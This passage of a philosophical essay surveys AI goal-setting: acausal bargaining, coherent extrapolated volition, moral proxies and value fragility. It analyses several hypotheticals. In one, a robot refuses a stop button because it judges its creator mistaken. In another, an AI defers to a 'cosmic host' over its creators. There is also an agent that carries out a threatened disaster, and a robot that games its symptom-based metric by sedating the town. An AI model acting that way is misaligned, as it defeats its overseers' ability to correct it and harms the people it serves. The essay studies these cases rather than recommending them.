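The robot would refuse to maximise the total, because it gets 100 cures by itself. Oesterheld prefers compromises in which everyone gains equally compared with no bargain, perhaps adjusted for the resources that each value system brings. But which gains are equal depends on the exchange rate between cures and paperclips. If one cure counted for ten paperclips, the same rule would give 106 cures and 72 paperclips. Also, no weights single out either of the last two rows, because a robot that maximises a weighted sum puts all its material into cures or all of it into paperclips unless a cure counts for exactly three paperclips. Oesterheld finds the same difficulty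 in a cake-sharing problem and leaves the right formula for further research.

Ada's share therefore depends on how much her robot controls and what it could achieve alone. It also depends on when the parties settle the weights. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will each press one of two buttons on a cake machine. One button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20% more cake to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, agent 2 has the opposite taste, and they don't yet know which flavour the machine makes. They agree that whoever prefers the flavour will get all the cake. If a portion of the preferred flavour is worth 2, that agent gets 2 from its own button and 2.4 from the other's, so each expects ½ × 4.4 = 2.2. Without a deal, each would press the button that sends cake to itself and expect 1.5. If the machine makes vanilla,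 agent 1 gets nothing, although it could have had 1 by ignoring the agreement. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit to weights before they learn facts like the flavour. A robot that bargains using everything Ada knows may therefore end up with a different share for her goal than one that bargains as if some of it were still unknown.

Oesterheld thinks the goal Ada writes still matters even if every wise agent ends up maximising the same compromise. Suppose *m* equally powerful civilisations each build an AI that joins the compromise. The goal that one civilisation gives its AI then has a weight of 1/*m* in all *m* AIs. With a thousand civilisations, Ada's goal would have a thousandth of the influence over each of a thousand AIs, which adds up to as much influence as full control over one of them. She would lose all of that influence if she wrote "paperclips" by mistake.

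Oesterheld is less sure whether AIs that want paperclips would recognise that other value systems originally had all the power, and give those values extra weight in the compromise. Creators would then get special weight even from AIs that didn't share their goals. He says he has only an intuition for this.

He also discusses building the compromise into an AI directly, so that it starts out with the goals of distant cooperators. That comes close to dropping the creator's goal before the bargaining starts, and he recognizes that if the theory is wrong, such an AI works for strangers who do nothing in return. An AI with its creator's goals and a sound decision theory can work out the compromise itself, and can stop if it discovers there is nobody to cooperate with. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper, now calls the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds", and according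 to its *Overview*, the idea isn't one of its current research priorities.

### From bargains to norms

Critch doubts that deals between pairs of civilisations are the best way to think about this. He describes an "acausal society" in which each civilisation has some kind of vote on what the whole society values or tolerates. Its members would find its norms by reasoning about what others who reason about norms would accept. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing roughly this all along. His best guess is that many of these norms concern respect for boundaries, such as getting a civilisation's consent before visiting it.

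Wei Dai asked why the result should be a set of norms, when each civilisation could work out its ultimate values, write them as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. Critch replied that merging leaves a civilisation vulnerable, because the parties have to decide whether to add or multiply their utility functions, and one of them may have exaggerated its preferences to exploit the procedure. In the original example, with 100 units on each side, suppose the agents add their scores and Ada has scored each cure as 10. Both agents then make only cures, 400 in all. Multiplying the gains prevents this, because a tenfold score increases every product by the same factor. An agent can still cheat by misreporting its disagreement point, which is what it could achieve alone. If the robot convinced its partner that it could have made 250 cures alone, the rule would give it about 308 cures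 and leave 275 paperclips.

A norm of consent would do more than a vote to protect a creator's share. Ada's civilisation would have only one vote among a vast number, but the norm would stop the others from overriding her at home. One reader asked why advanced civilisations would extend this protection to humans, who can contribute almost nothing. Oesterheld's possible answer is that a powerful civilisation may not know whether a more powerful one exists. If it spares weaker civilisations, it gains evidence that stronger ones that reason the same way will spare it too. This answer fails for a civilisation that knows it is the strongest, unless it is updateless.

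It is also unclear who belongs to the society. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suggested that it includes everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and follow them, which excludes anyone who tries to exploit them. Oesterheld similarly thinks that superrational agents lose nothing by leaving out those who never cooperate superrationally. If Ada reasons causally, she might be left out, and her goals would then count only because her robot takes part. Dai thought that most of the members might be AIs with goals their creators had not intended. The creators' goals would then have few advocates, and the norms might look strange to humans. Another critic said that nobody knows what most civilisations want, and that they may, for example, hate logarithmic spirals.

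Critch strongly suspects that the norms aren't compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. A reader asked whether systems that don't obey them would be pursuing their own goals badly. Christiano's idea works only if they would, because wisdom alone won't lead an AI to the common goal if it can ignore the norms and still get as much of what it wants.

Bostrom's unfinished draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) goes further than bargaining. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences dominate the cosmos, such as advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. If the host has norms, he argues, humans would have prudential and perhaps moral reasons to respect them, and any superintelligence humans build should be a "good cosmic citizen".

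Bostrom thinks such a citizen might be allowed to use some of its resources for its own purposes and might have some say in the norms, but its creators wouldn't decide how much. He lists possible schemes, including one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and extra votes for earlier civilisations, and he says humans shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to them. An AI fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, and its creators' goals would then get nothing from it. Bargaining could never lead to that result, because an agent that can do better alone has no reason to accept the deal. The robot would agree to shut down only if it already gave the host's wishes priority over Ada's, and Bostrom's moral reasons for deference wouldn't move a robot that cares only about cures.

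Bostrom is more encouraging about how much a small share could be worth. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for their goals with certainty than a 1% chance of a hundred, whereas an agent that values every paperclip equally would be indifferent. As an invented example, if one galaxy gave Ada 90% of everything she could want and a hundred gave her all of it, she could let other agents have ninety-nine and lose only a tenth of what she wanted. Bostrom infers that the host might prefer humans to succeed in giving AIs human goals if the AIs would otherwise have various competing goals that no amount of resources could satisfy. If the AIs would instead all share one goal that most of the host already had, the host might prefer humans to fail.

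## Whether the creator should count for more than anyone else

In a bargain, an agent's share depends on what it has to offer. Many people think the share should depend instead on how much the agent has at stake, whoever it is. Ada's robot would then treat her wishes like anybody else's. Some people think reason alone would lead the robot to do this, while others think somebody has to design it to.

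### Impartiality as a demand of rationality

The first view appeared in the comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ*. In one of the FAQ's examples, Jane is choosing between a hamburger and monkfish at a restaurant she doesn't know. Any cook can make an edible hamburger, but a bad cook makes terrible monkfish. Under the "maximin" rule, she should choose the option whose worst outcome is best, which is the hamburger. A vegan commenter objected to presenting her as a model of rationality, since her decision ignores the cow's preferences.

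The commenter starts from the premise that a rational agent must represent the world accurately, including the fact that other subjects' preferences are as real as its own. An agent feels its own preferences directly and has to infer everyone else's, but this difference in knowledge doesn't make the other preferences weaker. The commenter compares an agent that favours its own preferences to astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, and concludes that an ideally rational agent would weigh every preference by its strength, however little power its owner has.

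The commenter imagined two slave owners, Jill and Jane, who both want a comfortable life and know that their slaves want freedom even more. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because they can't force her to free them. On the commenter's view, Jill is ideally rational and Jane is only responding to power. A critic said that someone who favours himself may be a bastard but isn't irrational. The commenter asked whether the same is true of people who steal from their own pension funds. They can't feel what they will want at eighty, yet most of us would call them irrational for ignoring it. The critic answered that it was his own business which preferences he included.

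Another critic replied that a preference can't affect an agent's plans unless some mechanism connects the two. Natural selection gave people such a mechanism, which is why we care about our relatives and often about strangers. A machine that wants only paperclips has none. It could know exactly how much the slaves want to be free and use that knowledge only to predict when they will try to escape.

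That reply seems right. Knowing how strongly everyone wants something doesn't settle how much each person's wish should count, and a robot that gives a stranger no weight may have no false beliefs about the stranger. The pension example doesn't help either. Someone who cares about her old age and spends the money anyway is failing by her own standards. If she doesn't care about it, she is no more obviously irrational than Jane is.

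Comparing the strength of different people's preferences also requires an exchange rate, as comparing cures with paperclips did. The interval scales that crazy88 describes don't provide one, because they compare only the differences between one agent's own utilities. Someone has to choose a common scale for the robot, such as years of healthy life.

None of this makes impartiality irrational, because impartiality is a moral demand that decision theory neither includes nor excludes. The FAQ leaves the question of how to combine several people's preferences to a separate field, social choice theory. Ada can tell the robot to count everyone equally, and the robot can then maximise expected utility as well as any other robot. One of the critics warned that impartial agents will lose out to selfish competitors. That may be a reason not to build one, but it isn't evidence that the agent reasons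 badly.

### From an equal share to full control

A small example shows what changes when a creator counts for more. Ada has four neighbours, and the robot can spend the day visiting them at home, treating everyone at the pharmacy, or restocking the shelves. Let *w* be Ada's weight, and let the neighbours share the rest equally. If a plan does *a* units of good for Ada and *n* for each neighbour, its score is

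w × a + (1 − w) × n

| Plan | Good for Ada | Good for each neighbour | Score, w = 0.2 | Score, w = 0.4 | Score, w = 0.8 | Score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit neighbours | 1 | 8 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Treat everyone at the pharmacy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Restock the shelves | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

If all five people count equally, Ada's weight is 0.2 and the robot visits the neighbours. If her weight is between two sevenths (about 0.29) and 0.6, it works at the pharmacy, and above 0.6 it restocks the shelves. At every weight, the robot chooses the plan with the highest score. Causal, evidential and updateless agents could each use any of these weights.

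Giving Ada no special weight means setting *w* at 0.2 rather than 0, because at 0 she would be the only person in town whose illness didn't matter.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Someone still has to set the value at 0.2. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) accepts that the same is true of his own proposal for sharing control of a superintelligent AI, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and that it act where those wishes agree.

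Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so in an important sense Fred wants box B. A harder case is Fred's decision to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes nobody should kill out of hatred. If Fred would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded, Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

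The strength and clarity of people's extrapolated wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He treated all of this as a starting point, because the first thing people want, on reflection, might be a different procedure.

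In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. They are ordinary people who happen to have the job, and he didn't think that justified giving them extra weight. They may also be badly wrong about what matters. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, imagines ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values and committing the future to glorious deaths in battle. We may have blind spots just as large, and writing our present values into the AI would preserve them.

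Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who writes the goals. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who could build a superintelligence and were cautious enough to fear ruining the future. They would never agree to adopt his values, but he could advise them to distrust their present selves and extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. They would have reason to give him the same advice, so he follows it himself. Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world, can't use advice to get it, because Yudkowsky removes the adviser's name from any advice before considering it.

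If every project accepted this reasoning, they might have nothing left to fight over, though Yudkowsky said he didn't know. The argument has less force for a project that is sure to finish first, because it gains nothing from the others' restraint. Such a project would need to care about fairness for its own sake.

Programmers would still have some influence, because they have to define what extrapolating a wish means. Yudkowsky would let them try up to three definitions if the first ones gave unacceptable results. He measured their influence over the future by the information needed to choose among equally likely possibilities, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits for three definitions and four bits for sixteen. He warned strongly against trying sixteen, and he called searching for the definition that suited oneself gerrymandering.

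### Who gets a share

A commenter on Arbital's restatement thought equal shares were a strange way to prevent conflict, because they would take away most of the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to cause trouble. The commenter argued that it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away.

How much is enough depends on what each person could do alone. If Ada could finish the robot without help and give herself full control, she would get 10 from the restocked shelves, compared with only 1 from an equal share. If the neighbours could smash the robot and leave her with nothing, even 1 would be better than a fight. Unlike the argument from fairness, the argument from peace therefore favours the powerful, much as bargaining does.

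The commenter also listed other groups that might share control, including every creature whose wishes the AI could extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, and people who would have existed in future generations. Arbital prefers the people now alive, partly because many could accept this simple boundary in advance. Living people could still use their influence to protect animals or honour the dead. If they wouldn't want to do so on reflection, Arbital doubts that the programmers should have forced it on them.

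But Arbital includes infants and uncontacted tribes, although they, like cows, can't withdraw their support. Its reasons include that ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and that their relatives might object. The first reason is about fairness, and the vegan commenter could apply it to cows too. The second is about keeping the peace, so it doesn't support including people who have no influential relatives.

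Equal shares can also reward threats. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Let 1% of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1 to the other 99%, an empty one 0 and hell −100, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of them. They would do better to give the 1% everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky added this problem to Arbital's page in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, and agreed that it was reason enough not to bargain from such a lottery. An equal chance of being in charge is dangerous when some people could do far more harm than others could do good.

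### Authority without extra weight

Even without threats, most people's extrapolated wishes might be terrible. Suppose 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would still allow people to own artificial minds as slaves. In 2004 Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously but refused to add a list of rights to prevent it. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote ten, and he thought imposing his own choice would amount to taking over the world.

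He did allow the programmers to switch the AI off, but not to ask for a future more to their own liking. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

Arbital's restatement turns this into a longer procedure. The AI first works out what everyone would want. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and asks only whether they could accept the result. If they couldn't, it leaves out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if given the power, and asks again. If they refuse again, it shuts down. The contributors are allowed to refuse because fairness doesn't oblige them to run something they would regret having built.

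Authority to stop an agent is different from extra weight in its goals. Suppose Ada has an equal weight of 0.2 and a stop button. The robot still visits the neighbours, because the button does not change any plan's score. If she presses it, everybody gets nothing, including Ada, who would otherwise have had 1. A robot that gave all the weight to Ada's interests might still refuse to stop if it thought she was pressing the button by mistake and would be better off with the robot running.

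A developer may need to correct an agent whose faults it hasn't yet found. That is a reason for the developer to keep the power to correct the agent, but not for the agent to put the developer's profits ahead of other people's health.

Someone who holds only a veto can still use it to steer the outcome. Ada might threaten to press the button unless the robot restocks her shelves, and a robot that expected her to carry out the threat might give in. Arbital's proposal tries to prevent something similar by having the AI ignore any worry about the contributors' check when it extrapolates everyone's wishes, since people might otherwise shape their wishes in advance to please the contributors. It also forbids the contributors to reject an acceptable result in the hope of getting a better one. It is easier to specify that imagined voters ignore such considerations than to make real voters ignore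 them.

### The moral proxy problem

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that whom an agent serves can matter even when everyone agrees on the goal and counts every life equally. She considers artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, that aren't responsible for their own choices and so act as "moral proxies" for people. The moral proxy problem is to settle whom such an agent acts for. A car might act for its user, or for whoever would have been driving. It might also act for a designer or regulator, who in effect decides for thousands of cars at once.

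Thoma argues that when risk is involved, the right choice depends on whether individual users or a regulator makes it. Without risk, one might expect the two to agree. Where cars affect one another, users may want the same coordinated rules that a good regulator would choose, and where they don't, the right choice might seem to be the same whoever makes it.

Suppose a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number saved at the second is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so an agent that maximises expected lives saved sends the team there. It would still do so if the chance of saving three fell to 34%, because 0.34 × 3 = 1.02.

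Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. They may simply dislike the risk of saving nobody, without thinking that the third life matters less than the first. Designers usually rule this attitude out by building agents to maximise the expected value of whatever the goal measures, which makes the agents neutral about risk.

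She argues that if the centre acts as a proxy for an individual coordinator, it should reflect the coordinator's considered attitude to risk as well as their goals. It might have an adjustable setting for risk attitude. If nobody knows the coordinator's attitude, the designer might choose the most cautious of the reasonable ones, as people often do when they take risks for someone else. The centre would then sometimes go to the first accident.

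Suppose instead that a designer must choose one policy for a hundred such cases, all independent. Always going to the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, with less than a half-percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Choosing the first policy would be unreasonably cautious, so the designer should make the centre risk-neutral in each case.

Thoma's driving example works the same way. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person who may stumble into the road, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. The expected deaths are 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing. Some drivers would stay to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying kills 300 people on average and changing kills 200. The chance that changing kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

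Coordinating on the designer's policy doesn't improve anyone's odds in a single case, so a cautious coordinator doesn't have that reason to accept it. The centre can't act for both the coordinator and the designer, because they want it to do different things in the same situation. Acting for the coordinator respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but more people will almost certainly die overall. Acting for the designer saves those lives, but it gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Thoma doesn't say which is right in general.

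Ada's authority as a designer would count here only if she made many robots. If she built one robot for one rescue, she would face the same single gamble as a human coordinator. A hospital that bought a thousand robots from her would face a choice about many gambles, even though it hadn't designed the robots. The case for neutrality depends on controlling many decisions, and people other than the creator may do that too.

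Suppose you are one of four people waiting for rescue, one at the first accident and three at the second, and are equally likely to be any of them. Your chance of rescue is 25% if the team goes to the first accident and 37.5% (¾ × ½) if it goes to the second, where rescue has a 50% chance of success. You would want the team to gamble on the second even if the choice arose only once. The coordinator's caution then looks less like a reasonable preference about one's own affairs, because other people bear the risk.

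### Designing the boundaries of an agent

The choice between users and designers assumes that we know where one agent ends and another begins. Conitzer (2019) questions this assumption in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*. He observes that economists usually take an agent's identity, preferences and beliefs as given, but anyone who builds an AI system has to decide on all of them.

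For preferences, he suggests asking several of the people affected and combining their answers. Nobody can rank every situation that might arise with a car or in a hospital, so one could ask for exchange rates instead. A voter might say that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another. These rates have to be consistent, so if one A is worth two Bs and one B is worth three Cs, one A must be worth six Cs.

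Averaging the answers can undo this. Suppose a second voter says that one A is worth four Bs and one B is worth one C, so one A is worth four Cs. On average, one A is then worth three Bs, one B is worth two Cs, and one A is worth five Cs, but the first two rates imply that one A is worth six Cs. Even if Ada leaves the goals entirely to the town, she has to choose a method for combining the answers consistently, and different methods can favour different people. Conitzer offers his earlier work on such methods as a starting point, with significant limitations.

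He calls drawing an agent's boundaries "identity design". Cars of one make may share their software and data, which makes them look like parts of one large system, but an owner may still expect her car to put her safety first and keep her location private. The boundaries can differ for different purposes. Cars could share all their data while each protects its own passengers, or keep their data separate while each protects the passengers of every car.

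Privacy may require parts of a system to forget things, and the designer then has to decide what those parts should believe. Conitzer describes a car whose AI wakes only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the drivers are careful and meet one such situation, and half are careless and meet two. When the AI wakes, the probability that the driver is careful could be one half, because half the drivers are careful, or one third, because only a third of the awakenings happen in their cars. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem and still disagree about the answer.

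Conitzer suggests that a designer might not need to settle whether one third or one half is the right answer. In one class of cases, agents who follow causal decision theory and answer one third avoid combinations of bets that guarantee a loss, and so do agents who follow evidential decision theory and answer one half. In a slightly broader class, evidential agents can accept such combinations, so a designer can't always choose an agent's beliefs first and its decision theory later.

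He also points out that designers can commit their agents in advance and might as well do so. If two cars of the same make meet and both would do better by driving defensively, their designer can make both drive that way. But he rejects unlimited commitment. Suppose a perfect predictor pays an agent $100 if it expects that the agent, if not paid, would do something disastrous to everyone. According to Conitzer, functional decision theory tells the agent to carry out the disaster even if it learns of the offer only after the predictor has refused to pay. A creator who built such an agent to get the $100 would put everyone else at risk for a small private gain.

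Favouring some people can still have an impartial justification. Conitzer cites Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who argued in 2016 that people would be unlikely to buy self-driving cars that didn't put their occupants first. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, cars that favour their occupants might save more lives overall, because more people would buy them.

The same could be true of Ada. Suppose she will pay for the robot only if it gives her a weight of 0.4. It then works at the pharmacy and does 6 units of good for each of the five people, or 30 in all. A robot with equal weights would do 1 unit for Ada and 8 for each of the other four, or 33 in all, but she wouldn't build it. Someone who counted everybody equally would therefore prefer the robot that favours her. If she would have built the impartial robot anyway, the town would lose 3 units of good by giving her the extra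 weight.

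## What critics fear for human-made goals

A robot that gives Ada's preferences no more weight than her neighbours' still wants people cured. Critics fear that under a creatorless theory, the robot might drop that goal too, once it decides that coming from a creator is no reason to respect a goal. Newsome anticipated this fear, admitting that his idea could look like value deathism. Nesov introduced that term in 2010, in a reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson. Neither was discussing decision theory, but both had written calmly about a future in which human values change.

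### Goertzel and Hanson on changing values

Goertzel wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) to answer people who had told him that his AI project might kill everyone. He traced their fear to the Singularity Institute, the research group Yudkowsky founded, and reconstructed its reasoning in four steps. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably be unfriendly to humans. Second, an AI that started with roughly human values would soon lose its respect for them. Third, past a certain level of intelligence, an AI would probably improve itself so fast that nobody could stop it. Fourth, unless its builders had proved its design friendly, such an AI would probably not respect anyone's right to exist.

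Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the rest. He doubted that human value is fragile and called it "fairly robust", because it has changed throughout history, already takes many forms and will probably keep changing along with AI. He was predicting that human values would survive in some form, not saying that losing them would be fine. He also called the ethics of AI a very important problem. He planned to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behave, and only then decide whether to build anything more powerful. He expected AIs to learn human values mostly by living among people, because he thought those values were too fuzzy to state as a precise goal.

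In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson (2010) doubted that a machine in somebody's basement could take over the world within a month, but he thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures whose values differed from ours and whose behavior we would dislike. He saw little point in trying to prevent this any time soon, because he thought the risks of attempting a world government were worse. Our values already differ from those of earlier generations, and he considered it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to depart from ours in turn. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, he replied that their worries about AI hardly depend on how artificial our descendants are.

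### Nesov's argument

Nesov's post *Value Deathism* starts from attitudes to death. People who are sure that they will die, and don't want to, often persuade themselves that death is an illusion or that it is a good thing. Nesov calls the second attitude deathism. How hard death is to avoid and how bad it is are separate matters, he says, and beliefs about one shouldn't influence beliefs about the other. He thinks that people make the same mistake about the loss of their values. His argument has four steps:

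1. If future agents have values other than ours, they will not optimise the future by ours.
2. By our values, that future will be worse than it could have been.
3. This is so whether the values change suddenly or gradually.
4. The loss may be impossible to prevent, but that doesn't make it acceptable.

The second step is close to true by definition. Let U score futures by our values, let *x* be the best future anyone could bring about by that score, and let *y* be the future that agents with other values do bring about. Then

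U(x) ≥ U(y)

whatever *y* is. The two are equal only if the other agents happen to produce something that is also best by our values. But the inequality doesn't tell us how big the gap is, and most of the disagreement turns out to be about that.

One reply is that our values may not be fixed. red75, in *what does it mean to optimize future*, pointed out that optimising the future needn't mean maximising a function we know in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post wanted those who have seen what the future is like to make the decisions about it, and wanted his own values to be updated in the same way if he lived that long. Another commenter mentioned ancestors who disapproved of lending money at interest and might have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy.

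Nesov can accept most of this. In the discussion he treated people as knowing their own values only roughly and able to understand them better, so the ancestors who changed their minds about loans would have lost nothing by their own standards. But this reasoning applies only to changes we would approve of if we understood them. The competition Hanson describes favours whatever spreads, whether or not we would approve.

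The third step is the least obvious, because gradual change feels harmless. Suppose Ada's robot, which cares only about cures, builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. Each successor keeps 99% of its predecessor's weight on cures and gives the rest to paperclips, and each unit of material makes either one cure or one paperclip. After 68 successors the weight on cures is about 0.505, so every robot has made only cures. The 69th successor's weight on cures is just below a half, so it makes only paperclips. Nobody replaced the robot's goal, and nobody watching the robots' work would have noticed a change until the cures stopped. The town got more cures than it would have after a sudden replacement, but everything after that is just as bad.

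Several commenters attacked the fourth step. One imagined somebody whose deepest wish is to square the circle with ruler and compass, and thought that when he learns this is impossible, he should stop wanting it as well as stop trying. But he can sensibly stop trying and still want it, just as a doctor who can't save a patient stops the treatment without concluding that the death was a good thing. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* quotes a view that does seem to let feasibility decide what is good. On this view, you should treat any trait of yours that doesn't help your line survive selection as a mistake, and try to get rid of it. This fits Nesov's label much better than anything in the passages he quotes from Goertzel and Hanson.

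Another commenter asked whether it is equally defeatist to give up on becoming ruler of the universe. He would enjoy the job, but he thought that trying to get it would be counterproductive. His question exposes a gap in Nesov's argument as a guide to action. Nesov shows that we shouldn't call a loss acceptable because it is hard to prevent, but he doesn't show how much we should risk to prevent it. Hanson was no more a deathist than a patient who refuses a dangerous operation, since he had already granted that the change would not be ideal and only thought that preventing it would require too great a sacrifice.

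Some numbers show what the two sides need to settle. Suppose that, by our present values, a future guided by them is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future guided by changed values is worth D. Somebody proposes a project to preserve our values permanently, which has a probability *r* of killing everyone and otherwise succeeds. The project is worth attempting only if

100(1 − r) > D

If D is 95, we should accept a risk of up to 5%. If D is 60, the limit is 40%, and if D is 1, it is 99%. This consequence frightened a commenter on Nesov's post. He argued that if all intelligent life thought its own values so important, it would accept ever greater risks of destroying all life for a chance to preserve them, and that the danger would be worse because groups with different values would all be taking these risks.

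### How fragile human values are

Yudkowsky thinks D is close to zero. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He imagines minds that each have all but one part of human values. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. One that wanted the feeling of discovery or friendship, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything or had any friends, would just give itself those feelings. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he isn't sure this is possible.

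An agent that only wants to maximise something needs to explore just enough to find a good option, and then does best to repeat it. An advanced mind therefore need not get bored as humans do. Yudkowsky sees the human wish for novelty for its own sake as an accident of how natural selection built us.

Yudkowsky also answers people who find this view provincial and would gladly leave the universe to strange beings with interests of their own. He would be delighted by such a universe too, but he argues that this delight is itself a human value, and that if no agent holds it, no agent will act to bring those beings about. People who raise this objection imagine aliens with marketplaces and love affairs, but he thinks a universe filled with paperclips is more likely.

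That seems a good reply to anyone who expects every future to be interesting. It is weaker evidence that small differences ruin everything, because each example removes a whole dimension of value. Carlsmith (2024), in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, cites Katja Grace for this objection and then reconstructs a more general argument, known as "extremal Goodhart". Two scoring rules that agree closely about ordinary options can still disagree about extreme ones, so an agent powerful enough to reach the extremes may get a top score by one rule and a terrible one by the other.

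For example, suppose Ada measures cures by how few people in town report symptoms. Among ordinary ways of running a pharmacy, the one that leads to the fewest reports probably also cures the most people. But a robot that can carry out any plan might sedate the whole town, which would stop all the reports without curing anyone.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, and says its supporters need to explain when and why the two scores diverge. The argument also depends on some agent optimising the future very hard for one goal. If many agents shared power and none could remake the world alone, a slightly wrong goal might do little damage. But if they also had to compete, as Hanson expects, the pressure to survive could optimise the future in place of a single agent.

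### Distrust of other humans

Carlsmith worries mainly about applying the same reasoning to people. Some of his friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in a machine that supplies wonderful experiences of things that aren't happening. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. If the friends still held these views after careful reflection, they would be much like paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's standpoint.

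People with very similar values can still want very different futures. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian wants as little suffering as possible. They may give to the same charities, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might define perfect pleasure slightly differently. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so their ideal universes would favor different people.

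Carlsmith calls the claim that humans would all agree if they reflected long enough a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The usual reason for expecting an AI's values to drift is that facts correct a wrong belief, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, so a mind that resolves its own contradictions could end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans. Humans start out much closer to one another than to an AI, but nobody has shown that they start out close enough to end up agreeing.

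This reasoning ultimately implies that people can't trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later selves, who might change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But if small differences between humans aren't fatal, small differences between humans and some AIs may not be either.

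This matters for Ada because people who want to protect human goals from a theory that gives creators' preferences no special weight usually speak as if all humans shared the same goals. If values are as fragile as the general argument implies, she has almost as much reason to keep the robot away from her neighbours' goals as from a paperclip enthusiast's. If values are less fragile, she can let the town share control, and she also has less to fear from a robot whose goals differ slightly from everyone's.

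### Three claims that are easy to run together

A creatorless theory attracts Nesov's criticism because it is easy to slide from a modest claim to a drastic one. At least three claims are involved:

- Human goals have no authority merely because humans built the agent.
- The agent should not have human goals.
- It does not matter if human goals are lost.

Imagine two robots with identical code. Ada wrote one, and the other came from a very unlikely series of copying errors. Someone who thinks authorship carries no authority will treat them alike. But both robots want people cured, and the sick have as much reason to welcome one as the other. The conclusion that neither robot should want cures follows only if the sole good reason for an agent to have a human goal is that a human gave it one, and hardly anyone believes that. Whether people get their medicine matters just as much if Ada has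 no authority.

One can also oppose giving an agent human goals because losing those goals would be terrible, and even a slightly wrong copy of them might be a disaster. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky on an alternative, which is to build an AI that doesn't want exactly what we want but still somehow leaves us alive and in charge. Anyone who fears a flawed copy might prefer this kind of AI, if somebody could make it work.

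Value deathism is the claim that the loss of human goals doesn't matter because it is hard to prevent. A theory about the authority of creators doesn't depend on that reasoning. Even someone who rejected that authority and therefore stopped caring about human goals would be making a different mistake from the one Nesov describes.

How much a creatorless rule endangers human-made goals in practice depends partly on how the creator wrote them. Suppose a robot's decision theory makes it disregard anything that rests only on the authority of its creator, Ada. The robot would keep the goal that people should be cured, since that goal doesn't mention Ada, but if its goal were to do whatever Ada wants, it would have no goal left. The criticism is therefore fair for a theory that removes the creator's goals and puts nothing in their place. Newsome wanted to replace them with objective morality, so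 he would presumably have regretted the loss of human goals only where they were correct.

### What else could put human goals into an agent

Critics can grant that the three claims are separate and still ask where a robot will get human goals if its creator doesn't supply them. One commenter on Hanson's post argued that no AI could keep a goal like making paperclips, because it would see that the goal was arbitrary and could be changed to anything else. Another replied, in line with the orthogonality thesis, that an AI might well notice this but would need a reason to change its goal, and that its reasons come from the goals it already has.

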